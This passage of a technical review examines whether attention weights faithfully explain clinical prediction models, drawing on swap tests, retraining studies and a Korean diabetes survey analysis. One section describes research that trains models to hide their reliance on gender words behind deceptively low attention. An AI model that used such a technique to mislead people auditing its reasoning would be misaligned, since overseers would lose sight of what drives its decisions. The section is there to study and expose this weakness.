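Plausibility is a reasonable goal in medical coding. A coder needs evidence in the record that would justify the code to an insurer or auditor, and can open the note to check whether a highlighted passage provides it. If the passage records chronic atrial fibrillation, the coder can approve that code even if the model based its prediction on a prescription for a blood thinner. If the passage is useless, the coder loses a little time. The highlight works like a search result, and how it was produced hardly matters, so a text search or a language model may serve the coder better than attention. Beckh and colleagues make a similar assumption when they give credit to highlights within ten tokens of the marked evidence, since the coder only has to find the right place.

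That argument doesn't apply to predicting death in hospital. A doctor can check that a note mentions kidney failure, but nothing in the record can confirm that the patient will die. To decide how far to trust the prediction, the doctor needs to know whether the model relied on the kidney failure or on a missing weight measurement.

Plausible highlights can also keep coders from noticing that a model relies on a shortcut. If a model predicted pneumonia from a standard phrase in one ward's notes while the display highlighted "consolidation", the coders would not know that a new note template could make the predictions worse.

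Convincing highlights are most dangerous when the predicted code is wrong, because they could persuade a coder to approve it. Most comparisons with marked evidence can't measure this risk, because annotators mark evidence only for codes that belong to the record. Beckh and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own evaluation, which includes codes the model missed (212 of the 586 cases for their better model) but none that it assigned wrongly. Shing and colleagues likewise used only encounters that had the code. High agreement in these studies therefore doesn't show that a coder could use the highlights to catch wrongly assigned codes.

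## Swapping the attention over clinical notes without changing the prediction

One way to test whether a model needed the highlighted words is to change the attention weights inside the trained model, keep the patient's notes the same, and compute the prediction again. If very different weights give the same prediction, it is hard to argue that the words with the highest weights caused it. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) made this argument about text models in general. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) then applied it to hospital notes.

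### The argument and the five clinical tasks

Jain and Wallace reason that if attention weights explain predictions, words with high weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction. In their opening example, a model gives a film review a score of 0.01, which means clearly negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that puts the attention on "was" instead and leaves the score at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output, so highlighting "waste" as the reason is misleading.

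Jain and colleagues used clinical notes to make five kinds of prediction. Three use MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care, death within a year, and which of 25 common conditions the patient has. The other two use records from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital. Separate models for hips and knees predict whether the patient will return within 30 days because of a complication. The notes average about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient, depending on the task.

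The researchers also varied the encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors before attention combines them. Their recurrent encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory), an RNN that processes the text in both directions, so the vector at each position can carry information from anywhere in the notes. In the convolutional encoder, each vector depends on a few neighbouring words, and in the projection encoder, it depends only on the word at that position.

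### Attention compared with gradients

Jain and colleagues ranked the words in each patient's notes twice, once by attention weight and once by gradient size, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of words in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. The table gives the average tau for each task, first for the negative class (patients without the outcome) and then for the positive class.

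| Task | Recurrent encoder | Projection encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| Death within a year | 0.33, 0.35 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Knee complications | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Hip complications | 0.24, 0.33 | 0.59, 0.55 |
| 25 conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 |

The rankings agree on roughly 62 to 75 percent of pairs with the recurrent encoder and on 78 to 95 percent with the projection encoder.

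Part of that difference is built into the calculation. The researchers hold the attention weights fixed when they compute the gradient. If $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, $\theta$ holds the output weights and $s$ is the output before the sigmoid, the gradients for word $x_t$ are

$$\text{projection: } \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \qquad\quad \text{recurrent: } \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \sum_u \alpha_u\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_u}{\partial x_t}$$

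In the projection model, a word's own attention weight is a factor in its gradient, so the attention and gradient rankings must agree to some extent. In the recurrent model, changing one word changes the vectors at many positions, and the gradient sums all of those effects. This formula doesn't fully explain the contrast between encoders, because Jain and Wallace also measured importance by deleting one word at a time and rerunning the model. Attention agreed with this measure far better for projection encoders too, by about 0.375 on average.

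Tau is a fairly coarse measure for notes this long. A text of 3,900 words has about 7.6 million pairs of words, and in most of them neither word matters to the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise. But they point out that the same noise should affect every comparison, and gradients agreed with the deletion measure much better than attention did. They also accept that attention could agree with the other measures about the few most important words. A display usually highlights only those words, so the highlights could be right despite a tau of 0.35.

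### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second property, Jain and colleagues kept the trained model and its word vectors but replaced the attention weights. In the simpler version of the test, they shuffled each patient's weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction.

The adversarial version searches for the most different weights that leave the prediction almost the same:

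$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde{p} - p| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ and $p$ are the original weights and predicted probability, and $\tilde{\alpha}$ and $\tilde{p}$ are the new ones. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both. For text classification, Jain and Wallace allowed the probability to change by at most 0.01.

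In one case from MIMIC-III, the search moved the attention to different parts of the notes while the output changed only from 0.694 to 0.699. Jain and colleagues report that predictions stayed the same in a significant majority of cases for all three encoders, though they present these results as plots and give no overall percentage. They conclude that we can't say the model made a prediction because it attended to certain words.

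### How different weights can give the same output

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the output in a way that makes this result easier to understand. Because the weights sum to one, the output before the sigmoid is a weighted average of one score per position:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = \theta \cdot h_t + b$$

The score $z_t$ is the output the model would give if all the attention were on position $t$. Changing the weights changes the output only if the scores differ between positions.

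In an invented example, a model predicts death from a note with the words "sepsis", "overnight" and "family". With a projection encoder, only "sepsis" has a high attention score. A recurrent encoder can carry information about sepsis into the vector for the next word, so "overnight" gets a high score too.

| Weights on "sepsis", "overnight", "family" | Recurrent encoder (scores 2.0, 2.0, 0.1) | Projection encoder (scores 2.0, 0.1, 0.1) |
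|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.81 (86% risk) | 1.62 (83% risk) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.81 (86% risk) | 0.29 (57% risk) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.48 (62% risk) | 0.29 (57% risk) |

With the recurrent encoder, moving the attention from "sepsis" to "overnight" does not change the predicted risk, although a clinician would find a highlight on "sepsis" convincing and one on "overnight" baffling. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights is 0.31, a little under half the maximum. With the projection encoder, the same move lowers the predicted risk by 26 points.

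The example also shows a weakness of the shuffling test, which is that the median change can be zero even when the weights sometimes affect the prediction. Two thirds of the possible shuffles leave the recurrent model's output at 1.81, so the median change is zero, but the remaining third lower the risk from 86 to 62 percent.

A swap can succeed even with a projection encoder, which doesn't spread information between positions, because clinical notes contain repetition. If a patient's notes mention sepsis twice, both mentions can score 2.0, and an adversarial search can move the attention from one to the other without changing the output. This is harmless, since either highlight would point the clinician to sepsis. Jain and Wallace recognise that their search may find equally plausible alternative explanations, though they would prefer a model to highlight all of them.

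### Replacing the weights with those of a logistic regression

Besides shuffled weights, which are arbitrary, Jain and colleagues tried weights that have a clear meaning in a different model. They trained a logistic regression on the words in the notes, which gives each word a coefficient, the amount it adds to the log-odds of the outcome. They then applied a softmax to the absolute values of the coefficients for the words in a patient's notes and called the result log-odds attention.

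In one experiment, they put these weights into an LSTM already trained with ordinary attention. In another, they trained an LSTM with these weights from the start, so it never learned attention weights of its own. The table gives the AUC for each version.

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM, no attention | LSTM, learned attention | Log-odds weights at test time | Log-odds weights in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
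| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Substituting the new attention weights at test time lowered performance by at most three points on four of the tasks. The largest drop was five points, on the task covering the 25 conditions. The apparent improvement on the knee task means little, because only 48 patients in that test set had a complication.

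The swap hurt performance somewhat more than AUC suggests. The area under the precision-recall curve depends more on how well a model picks out the few patients who have the outcome. The swap lowered this area from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions. The learned weights evidently contributed something to the predictions that the regression's weights couldn't replace.

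The log-odds weights may also be a weaker competing explanation than they appear. Unless some coefficients are large, a softmax over thousands of words is nearly uniform, as it is over MMUGL's long lists of report concepts. In that case, the experiment would mostly show that the LSTM works about as well when it averages over the whole text.

### Why attention still makes the model more accurate

Adding attention raised the LSTM's AUC by 8 to 13 points, with an average of 10. Attention can help this much even though swapping its weights hardly changes the predictions, because it also gives the output a direct connection to every position in the text. An LSTM without attention usually has to carry everything it needs through thousands of words to its final hidden state. During training, the direct connection also lets the model learn from a relevant word wherever it occurs.

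The log-odds experiment supports this explanation. The LSTM trained with the regression's weights instead of learned attention weights got nearly all of the improvement, or more. A large gain from adding attention is therefore not evidence that the learned weights explain the predictions. Jain and colleagues didn't train an LSTM with equal weights on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from emphasising informative words and how much from the direct connection alone.

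The logistic regression results in the first column of the table may matter more to a hospital. Logistic regression matched the LSTM with attention to within a point of AUC on every task, and its coefficients show exactly how much each word adds to the prediction. On these data, a developer who wanted an explanation could have used the simpler model with little or no loss in performance.

### One explanation among several

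In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe, who also helped develop CAML, and Pinter find the comparison with gradients convincing but reject Jain and Wallace's conclusion from the swaps. They point out that a trained model can't use just any attention weights. Training adjusts the encoder, the attention component and the output weights together, and the attention component computes its weights from the text. Jain and Wallace bypass the attention component and choose new weights for each text separately. No model produces these weights, so they don't represent a rival model that makes the same predictions for different reasons, and no clinician would ever see them as an explanation. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) similarly argues that perhaps no change to the input could produce such weights.

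Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray could perhaps have reached the same diagnosis from the patient's cough and fever, but the X-ray would still be a true account of how the doctor reached it. They add that alternatives are almost inevitable in a yes-or-no prediction, because the model reduces each position in the text to a single number. For a text with $T$ positions, the weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must sum to one and give the right output. For an average patient in the task of predicting death, that leaves about 3,900 independent ways to vary the weights. A search with so much freedom will nearly always find different weights that give the same prediction, whether or not the original weights were faithful.

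This is a good answer to the adversarial search, which looks for weights that preserve the output. It is a weaker answer to the shuffling test, because the shuffles are random and not chosen to preserve the output. If most shuffles leave a prediction unchanged, the output is insensitive to where the attention goes. The model may still have computed its weights in a meaningful way, but a reader can learn little from a highlight about what the prediction depended on.

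### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose their own tests and run them on several datasets, including two that Jain and Wallace built from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. One task is to tell whether a summary has the code for diabetes, and the other is to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests whether each task needs learned attention by training the LSTM with equal weights on every word. On two sets of news articles, F1 fell by less than one point. The paper drops both datasets because "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it." Learned attention mattered more on the clinical tasks, where equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

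Eight copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, gave widely varying attention weights for summaries without diabetes, even though nobody was trying to change the weights. Very different adversarial weights are therefore less surprising for these patients. This is a stronger argument against the adversarial search than for attention as an explanation, because a clinician could also see different highlights after routine retraining.

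Another test checks whether the attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. The researchers trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and made it combine the words using weights it had not learned itself.

| Weights given to the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
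| Attention from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Attention from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the LSTM's attention helped more than the weights the simple network learned, so that attention clearly isn't arbitrary. The adversarial weights, from the experiment described below, were much less useful. But for anaemia, they worked just as well as the LSTM's original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that this is partly because the adversarial weights for anaemia were closer to the originals.

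If the LSTM's attention helps a second network detect diabetes, the highlighted words must contain information about diabetes. This result doesn't show that the attention is faithful, because the LSTM could have taken that information from somewhere else in the summary.

Their last test answers their own objection about weights that no model produces. They trained a complete second LSTM to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible:

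$$L = |\tilde{p} - p| - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{\alpha} \,\|\, \alpha)$$

KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. One such model for diabetes reached an average JSD of 0.41. Its F1 of 0.775 matched the original's, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.015 on average. The anaemia model had a JSD of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.942. When the researchers pushed the diabetes model's attention further from the original, to a JSD of 0.65, its F1 fell to 0.690, below the result for equal weights.

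So rival models do exist, up to a point. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, but maintain that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can change. Tutek and Šnajder suspect that the method used to train these rivals makes them too hard to find. The second model must copy even the original's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the text and perhaps similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method worked for classification but failed to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

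### Training a model to hide what it uses

An adversarial model only has to make its attention different. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep their attention away from particular words while still using them. They chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \text{forbidden}} \alpha_i\Big)$$

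The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches one.

One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened this pattern by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians. An ordinary LSTM gave gender words such as "she" and "Mr" 50.3 percent of its attention and was right 96.4 percent of the time. Training with a penalty for attention to these words reduced their share to 0.08 percent and left accuracy at 96.4 percent. An LSTM given biographies without any gender words reached only 93.3 percent, so the penalised model must still have been using those words.

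Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes in 66 percent of cases with ordinary attention and in none with deceptive attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving ordinary attention 3.00 and deceptive attention 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Attention trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because it usually highlighted a single uninformative word. The deceptive model was much more convincing because it still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

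Pruthi and colleagues also investigated where the hidden information went. The task was to identify a person's gender from a biography in which only the pronouns determined the correct answer. After training the models with the penalty, they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The LSTM was still right more than 99 percent of the time, because its encoder had already copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. Accuracy for a model without this encoder fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

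That simpler model had hidden the pronouns differently, by giving them tiny attention weights and making their vectors much longer to compensate. Kobayashi and colleagues found the reverse for BERT's separator token, which gets large weights but has short vectors.

A complete trained model computes these weights from the text, so the objection about detached weights doesn't apply. The experiment shows that a model can give a word low attention and still use it. These models were trained with a penalty that encouraged this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models do the same. But it does mean that a hospital couldn't tell from the attention on words about patients' ethnicity or insurance status whether a model used that information.

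### How much depends on the encoder

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, provide separate evidence that the encoder matters. Using reviews and questions from the web, they set attention weights to zero, starting with the highest, until the predicted class changed. With recurrent encoders, they often had to zero a large share of the weights. Convolutional encoders required far fewer, and models with no encoder required fewer still. Ranking words by attention was generally at least as good as ranking them by gradient in the models with no encoder, but worse in most of the models with encoders.

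Stacking recurrent layers appears to make it easier to change a model's attention without changing its prediction. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of models that classified posts as being about baseball or hockey. F1 fell by 14.1 points with one layer, by 5.6 with two and not at all with three. Transformers also mix information between positions, often over many more layers.

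These results favour clinical models that encode each word using only nearby text, such as CAML. Choosing one may not reduce accuracy much, since Jain and Wallace found that simpler encoders did about as well as the LSTM on text classification. But using only nearby text doesn't make the attention weights faithful. Jain and colleagues could also change the attention in models with convolutional and projection encoders without changing most predictions.

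Tutek and Šnajder kept the recurrent encoder and tried to limit the mixing. One of their methods penalises the model when the vector at a position moves too far from the vector of the word there. Another makes the model predict hidden words as an additional task. For anaemia, shuffling the attention lowered F1 by 37.7 points with the second method, compared with 22.4 without it, which suggests that the predictions depended more on where the attention was. F1 before shuffling fell slightly, from 92.4 to 89.7 percent.

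### Repeating the tests on discharge summaries

Some results on discharge summaries conflict with the claim that attention hardly matters. When Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of their standard models, F1 for anaemia fell by 22.4 points with one common form of attention and by 14.4 with another. On news articles, F1 fell by less than four points. For diabetes, every change they made to the weights reduced F1 to zero, so the model no longer correctly identified any diabetic patients.

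Jain and Wallace had already noticed that diabetes was different. Changing the attention affected the prediction a lot when the model had predicted diabetes, and little when it had not. They think this is because a few words indicate diabetes almost with certainty. If the attention moves away from those words, the predicted probability of diabetes drops sharply. A summary without diabetes has no such words, so moving the attention has little effect.

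Counting unchanged predictions can therefore mislead. About 80 percent of the summaries in the diabetes test set are negative. A shuffle could change the prediction for every diabetic patient and no one else, and predictions would still be unchanged "in a significant majority of cases". The outcomes in the study of clinical notes are also uncommon. For example, 14 percent of the test patients died within a year, and 8 percent of the knee patients had complications. Jain and colleagues plot patients with and without the outcome in different colours but summarise them together. The log-odds swap is better evidence, because the AUC for predicting death could not have stayed at 0.80 if the model could no longer distinguish the patients who died from the others. The task with the 25 conditions, which include diabetes, lost the most AUC in that swap, as one would expect if a few words often name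 the condition.

For clinical notes, the swaps refute the general claim that a recurrent model made its prediction because it attended to the highlighted words. Attention may still identify the deciding words when the notes contain an explicit diagnosis. Highlights are least informative when the model predicts that a patient does not have a condition, or when the evidence is spread across the notes, as it often is for readmission or death.

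The repeated tests by Wiegreffe and Pinter and by Tutek and Šnajder cover diabetes and anaemia, not readmission, death or surgical complications. In a 2025 study of coding models, Li and colleagues removed words instead of swapping attention weights. When they kept only the 200 tokens (words or word pieces) with the most attention, PLM-ICD lost about 10 percent of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25 percent on the full set. These tokens made up 11 to 16 percent of the text, so they contained much of the information the model needed. Yet removing them from the summaries hurt PLM-ICD less than LAAT, probably because the remaining text still contained enough evidence for the codes. The review *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* lists the lack of faithfulness testing as a research gap.

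## Retraining a diabetes model and comparing the variables it attends to

Swapping attention weights tests a single trained model. Another test is to retrain the model and check whether the new version gives high weights to the same inputs. Kim and colleagues did this in 2020 with a diabetes classifier. They also checked whether the variables with the most attention were those most strongly associated with diabetes in conventional statistical analyses.

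### A survey with blood glucose left in on purpose

The data come from the Korea National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, not from hospital records. This government survey interviews and examines a sample of households every year. Kim and colleagues pooled the data from 2010 to 2017, covering 33,065 people with an average age of 49. They kept 128 of 238 variables, dropping those that never varied, identified a participant or were missing for more than half of the people. Participants counted as having diabetes if a doctor had diagnosed it or if they took medication or insulin for it. Each person appears only once, so the data contain no sequence of visits.

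The researchers deliberately kept fasting blood glucose as an input. It is a very strong indicator of diabetes, so it should appear near the top of a useful ranking.

The models are about as simple as attention models get. Each variable's value is a single number $x_i$, and the model multiplies it by an attention weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i x_i\Big)$$

This is the single-attention model. The multi-attention model has 20 sets of weights and combines their 20 sums using a further weight $\lambda_m$ for each set. Rearranging the formula shows that each variable still has one overall weight:

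$$\sum_m \lambda_m \sum_i \alpha_{m,i}\,x_i = \sum_i \Big(\sum_m \lambda_m\,\alpha_{m,i}\Big) x_i$$

Kim and colleagues also built a probabilistic version of each model, intended to make the weights depend less on the randomness of training. The network computes a mean and a variance, then draws the relevance value from a normal distribution instead of computing it directly. They adapted the method from *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018), which tests it on three sets of health records with RETAIN as a baseline.

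### How well ten trainings agreed

The researchers divided the participants into ten parts and trained each model ten times, holding out a different part each time. Any two of the training sets, called folds, shared eight ninths of their participants before the researchers set some aside to decide when to stop training. For each fold, they pooled the attention weights into one score per variable, then correlated the scores between each of the 45 pairs of folds.

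| Model | AUC | Mean correlation between folds | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.977 | | |
| Single attention | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.236 |
| Multi-attention | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| Single attention, probabilistic | 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Multi-attention, probabilistic | 0.976 | 0.66 | 0.010 |

All the models predicted diabetes well, but the two ordinary attention models gave almost unrelated scores from one fold to the next, so the ranking from one fold was practically useless for predicting the ranking from another.

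The last column is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared attention scores, $H = \sum_i \alpha_i^2$. If one variable has all the attention, $H$ is 1, and if 128 variables share it equally, $H$ is 1/128, or about 0.008. The reciprocal, $1/H$, is the number of equally weighted variables that would give the same index. It is about 4 for the single-attention model, 21 for the multi-attention model and 100 for both probabilistic models.

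The single-attention model must have concentrated on different variables in different folds. Because the scores in a fold sum to one, the largest can't be smaller than the index $H$, so the largest score must have been at least 0.236 on average. Yet no variable's average over the ten folds was higher than 0.0615. A ranking by average score combines folds that favored different variables, and may not resemble the ranking from any one fold.

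### Why the probabilistic models were so consistent

The probabilistic models were consistent because they spread attention almost evenly. In the single-attention version, the amount of walking scored 0.050 and flu vaccination 0.017, but the sixth variable on the list scored 0.010, barely more than an equal share. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a penalty in the training loss that pulls the means of the normal distributions towards zero. When the relevance values are all close to zero, the softmax gives every variable nearly the same weight.

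One unusual variable can then produce a high correlation. Suppose walking scores 0.05 in every fold and the other 127 variables share the rest almost equally, with random differences of about 5 percent that are unrelated between folds. The correlation between two folds would be about 0.99, even though the order of the 127 variables was random. A correlation of 0.99 could therefore reflect one variable that scored high in both folds rather than a similar ranking of all 128.

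Kim and colleagues suggest weakening the penalty so that important variables can stand out, but they point out that there is no clear way to choose the setting. Developers can tune a model for accuracy, but they have no comparable measure for finding the setting that gives the best explanation.

A comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the consistency came from training. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, make this comparison for transformers that predict age from metabolic measurements. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices. If the product's rows become nearly identical, every variable appears to draw on the same few sources, but Biccari and colleagues warn that this alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything. Their trained networks produced different rankings from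 networks with random parameters, but they still decline to treat the scores as faithful. The complete rankings agreed only weakly with approximate SHAP values.

### Walking and home ownership, but not glucose

Fasting glucose was not among the six highest-scoring variables in any of the four attention models. The amount of walking appeared in all four lists. Home ownership and receiving a basic living allowance each appeared in one.

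The researchers based the conventional ranking on effect sizes. For continuous variables they used Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of people with and without diabetes, divided by the standard deviation. Age ranked first at 1.536 and fasting glucose second at 1.214. None of the top six variables in this ranking appeared in any of the attention lists. The researchers also ran regressions across all the variables and found no association between attention scores and effect sizes, with every p-value for attention above 0.47.

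Kim and colleagues conclude that it may not yet be desirable to rely on attention to judge the importance of variables in clinical settings. That advice is sensible, given how much the ordinary models' scores varied. The mismatch between attention scores and effect sizes supports it less strongly, because an effect size describes the population and not the model. The effect size for glucose would be 1.214 even if a model did not use glucose.

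A model can also ignore an important variable when it has a substitute. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months, provides much of the same information as fasting glucose. But substitution doesn't fully explain why fasting glucose was missing from the attention lists, because HbA1c and urine glucose were missing too. Models with AUCs of up to 0.976 probably used at least one of the three. To check, the researchers would have had to remove all three from a trained model's inputs and recompute the predictions, but they report no such test.

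The conventional ranking also has problems. It includes two survey weights, which correct for who took part and don't measure health. Kim and colleagues attribute their inclusion to chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of half a standard deviation among 33,065 people. The weights more likely appear because they vary with age, as diabetes does. The regressions also combine Cohen's d, which has no upper limit, with a measure for categorical variables that can't exceed 1.

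The effect size for HbA1c was −1.014, which would mean that people with diabetes have much lower levels than everyone else. This can't be right, since a high HbA1c is one of the criteria for the disease. The researchers replaced missing values with 99,999, which could reverse the sign if people without diabetes were more likely to lack the test. The survey began testing everyone aged ten or over only in 2011, according to *Changes in the management of hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and hypercholesterolemia* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023). But if only people with diabetes had the test in 2010, and each year contributed equally, the result would be about −0.4, so the missing year could explain only part of the error.

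### What the scores leave out of the prediction

The code for missing values also affects the attention models. The researchers scaled every real value to lie between 0 and 1, so a weight of 1 on a real value adds at most 1 to the weighted sum, while a weight of 0.001 on a missing value adds 100. All but six variables had missing values, about 10 percent on average, so a typical person was missing about 13 values. To predict well, a model had to keep its weights on missing values extremely small or cancel their effect in some other way. A variable's score may therefore partly reflect how often its values were missing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this coding is not robust.

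The nearly equal scores of the probabilistic models also can't explain their accuracy. If each person's weights were close to equal, the output would be roughly the average of 128 assorted variables, with glucose getting about 1 percent of the weight. Such an average would hardly distinguish people with diabetes from anyone else, yet the AUC was at least 0.965. Information about diabetes must have reached the output in a way the pooled scores don't show.

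Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, use a similar design that suggests how this could happen. Their model computes its weights as

$$\alpha = \text{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ holds all of a patient's values, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Every variable can therefore influence every weight. In a model of this kind, a high glucose value could raise the prediction by moving attention towards other variables with large values, while receiving little attention itself. The scores would then give no sign that glucose mattered.

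The simple formula for the diabetes models must also be missing a step. Neither the weights nor the inputs can be negative, so the weighted sum can't fall below zero and the predicted probability can't fall below 0.5. The models' average squared error was less than 0.02, which would be impossible if they gave everyone without diabetes a probability of at least 0.5. The full formula must therefore include a constant or a negative multiplier. If it is a multiplier, a high weight could mean that a variable lowered the predicted risk.

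Chen and colleagues' results show that attention sometimes gives the obvious variable a high weight. They predicted whether 736 heart failure patients at a Chinese hospital would return within a year. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, was among the ten highest-weighted variables for every patient. Three of the ten variables that ranked highest overall also had some of the largest coefficients in a logistic regression. These results are evidence only that the attention weights are plausible, because a hidden layer follows the weighted inputs and the researchers didn't test what happened when they removed a variable. They repeated their experiment ten times but averaged only the accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether retraining changed the attention weights.

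### Changing only the random seed

In the Korean study, the folds differed in their participants as well as in the randomness of training. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) changed only the random seed, which is the number that determines a model's random starting values and other random choices during training. They used ten different seeds to train models on real health records, for the diabetes and anaemia tasks from MIMIC-III discharge summaries.

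| Task and model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, convolutional | 87.4% | 2.3 |
| Diabetes, recurrent | 87.7% | 1.4 |
| Anaemia, convolutional | 90.6% | 1.0 |
| Anaemia, recurrent | 91.6% | 0.5 |

Accuracy varied little, but the attention weights varied a lot. Diabetes had the least stable attention of the binary tasks, which also included film reviews, news and tweets. Recurrent models were somewhat less stable than convolutional ones. Madhyastha and Jain report that, on average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important words (the top 20 percent by attention) changed from one seed to another. Two unrelated selections of that size would differ in about 80 percent of their words, so the highlights agreed more than chance would predict, but a clinician would still see about half of them change after retraining. These figures are for all the datasets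 together, not for the clinical notes alone.

The instability is probably worst for patients without diabetes, as it was when Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their own diabetes model. For patients with the disease, the few telltale words that Jain and Wallace describe would tend to draw every copy's attention to the same places.

Other explanation methods also gave results that changed with the seed. Gradients were about as unstable as attention on the diabetes notes, and LIME was also unstable on news articles and film reviews. Some of the variation may therefore come from the models themselves rather than from using attention to explain them.

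Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation by repeatedly averaging the network's parameters during training. For the convolutional diabetes model, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 2.3 to 0.25 points, but mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4 to 85.9 percent. The attention weights became more alike. They didn't test whether the more stable weights were more faithful.

### Retrained models can have different reasons

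Two copies of a model may rank variables differently because they use the record differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives an example with recurrent networks that predict acute kidney injury from health records. The researchers compared two networks that differed only in random seed, then altered the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in the records. Both networks changed some of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

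Faithful explanations of two such networks would also differ. The near-zero correlations in the Korean study therefore don't show that the ordinary models' weights were unfaithful, but they do show that a ranking from one trained model should not be presented as a finding about diabetes. Another model with the same design would probably rank the variables differently. The correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that the probabilistic weights were faithful either, because a display that gave every variable the same weight regardless of the model would be perfectly stable.

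Rankings can also agree across models with different designs. Li and Padman compared RETAIN with their own model on records of patients with kidney disease. Diabetes was the dominant predictor in both, and both also gave high scores to the same two laboratory markers and to the use of health services. This suggests that these variables are informative about kidney disease, but the comparison uses overall profiles, and the two models could still rank the variables differently for many individual patients.

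A developer could test whether the attention weights are faithful by removing the same variable from the inputs of each retrained model. If they are, the prediction should change most in the models that gave that variable the most attention.

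## Attention scores from language models that read patient records

Developers can also convert a patient's record into text and train a large language model to predict the outcome from it. Two studies from 2026 do this with 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, a family of language models that Meta lets anyone download. These versions have 32 layers of 32 heads each, while MMUGL's encoder has one or two layers. They write their answer one token at a time, and every head computes new attention weights for each token. In both studies, the researchers present attention scores as evidence of what the model relied on.

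### Predicting who will drop out of HIV care

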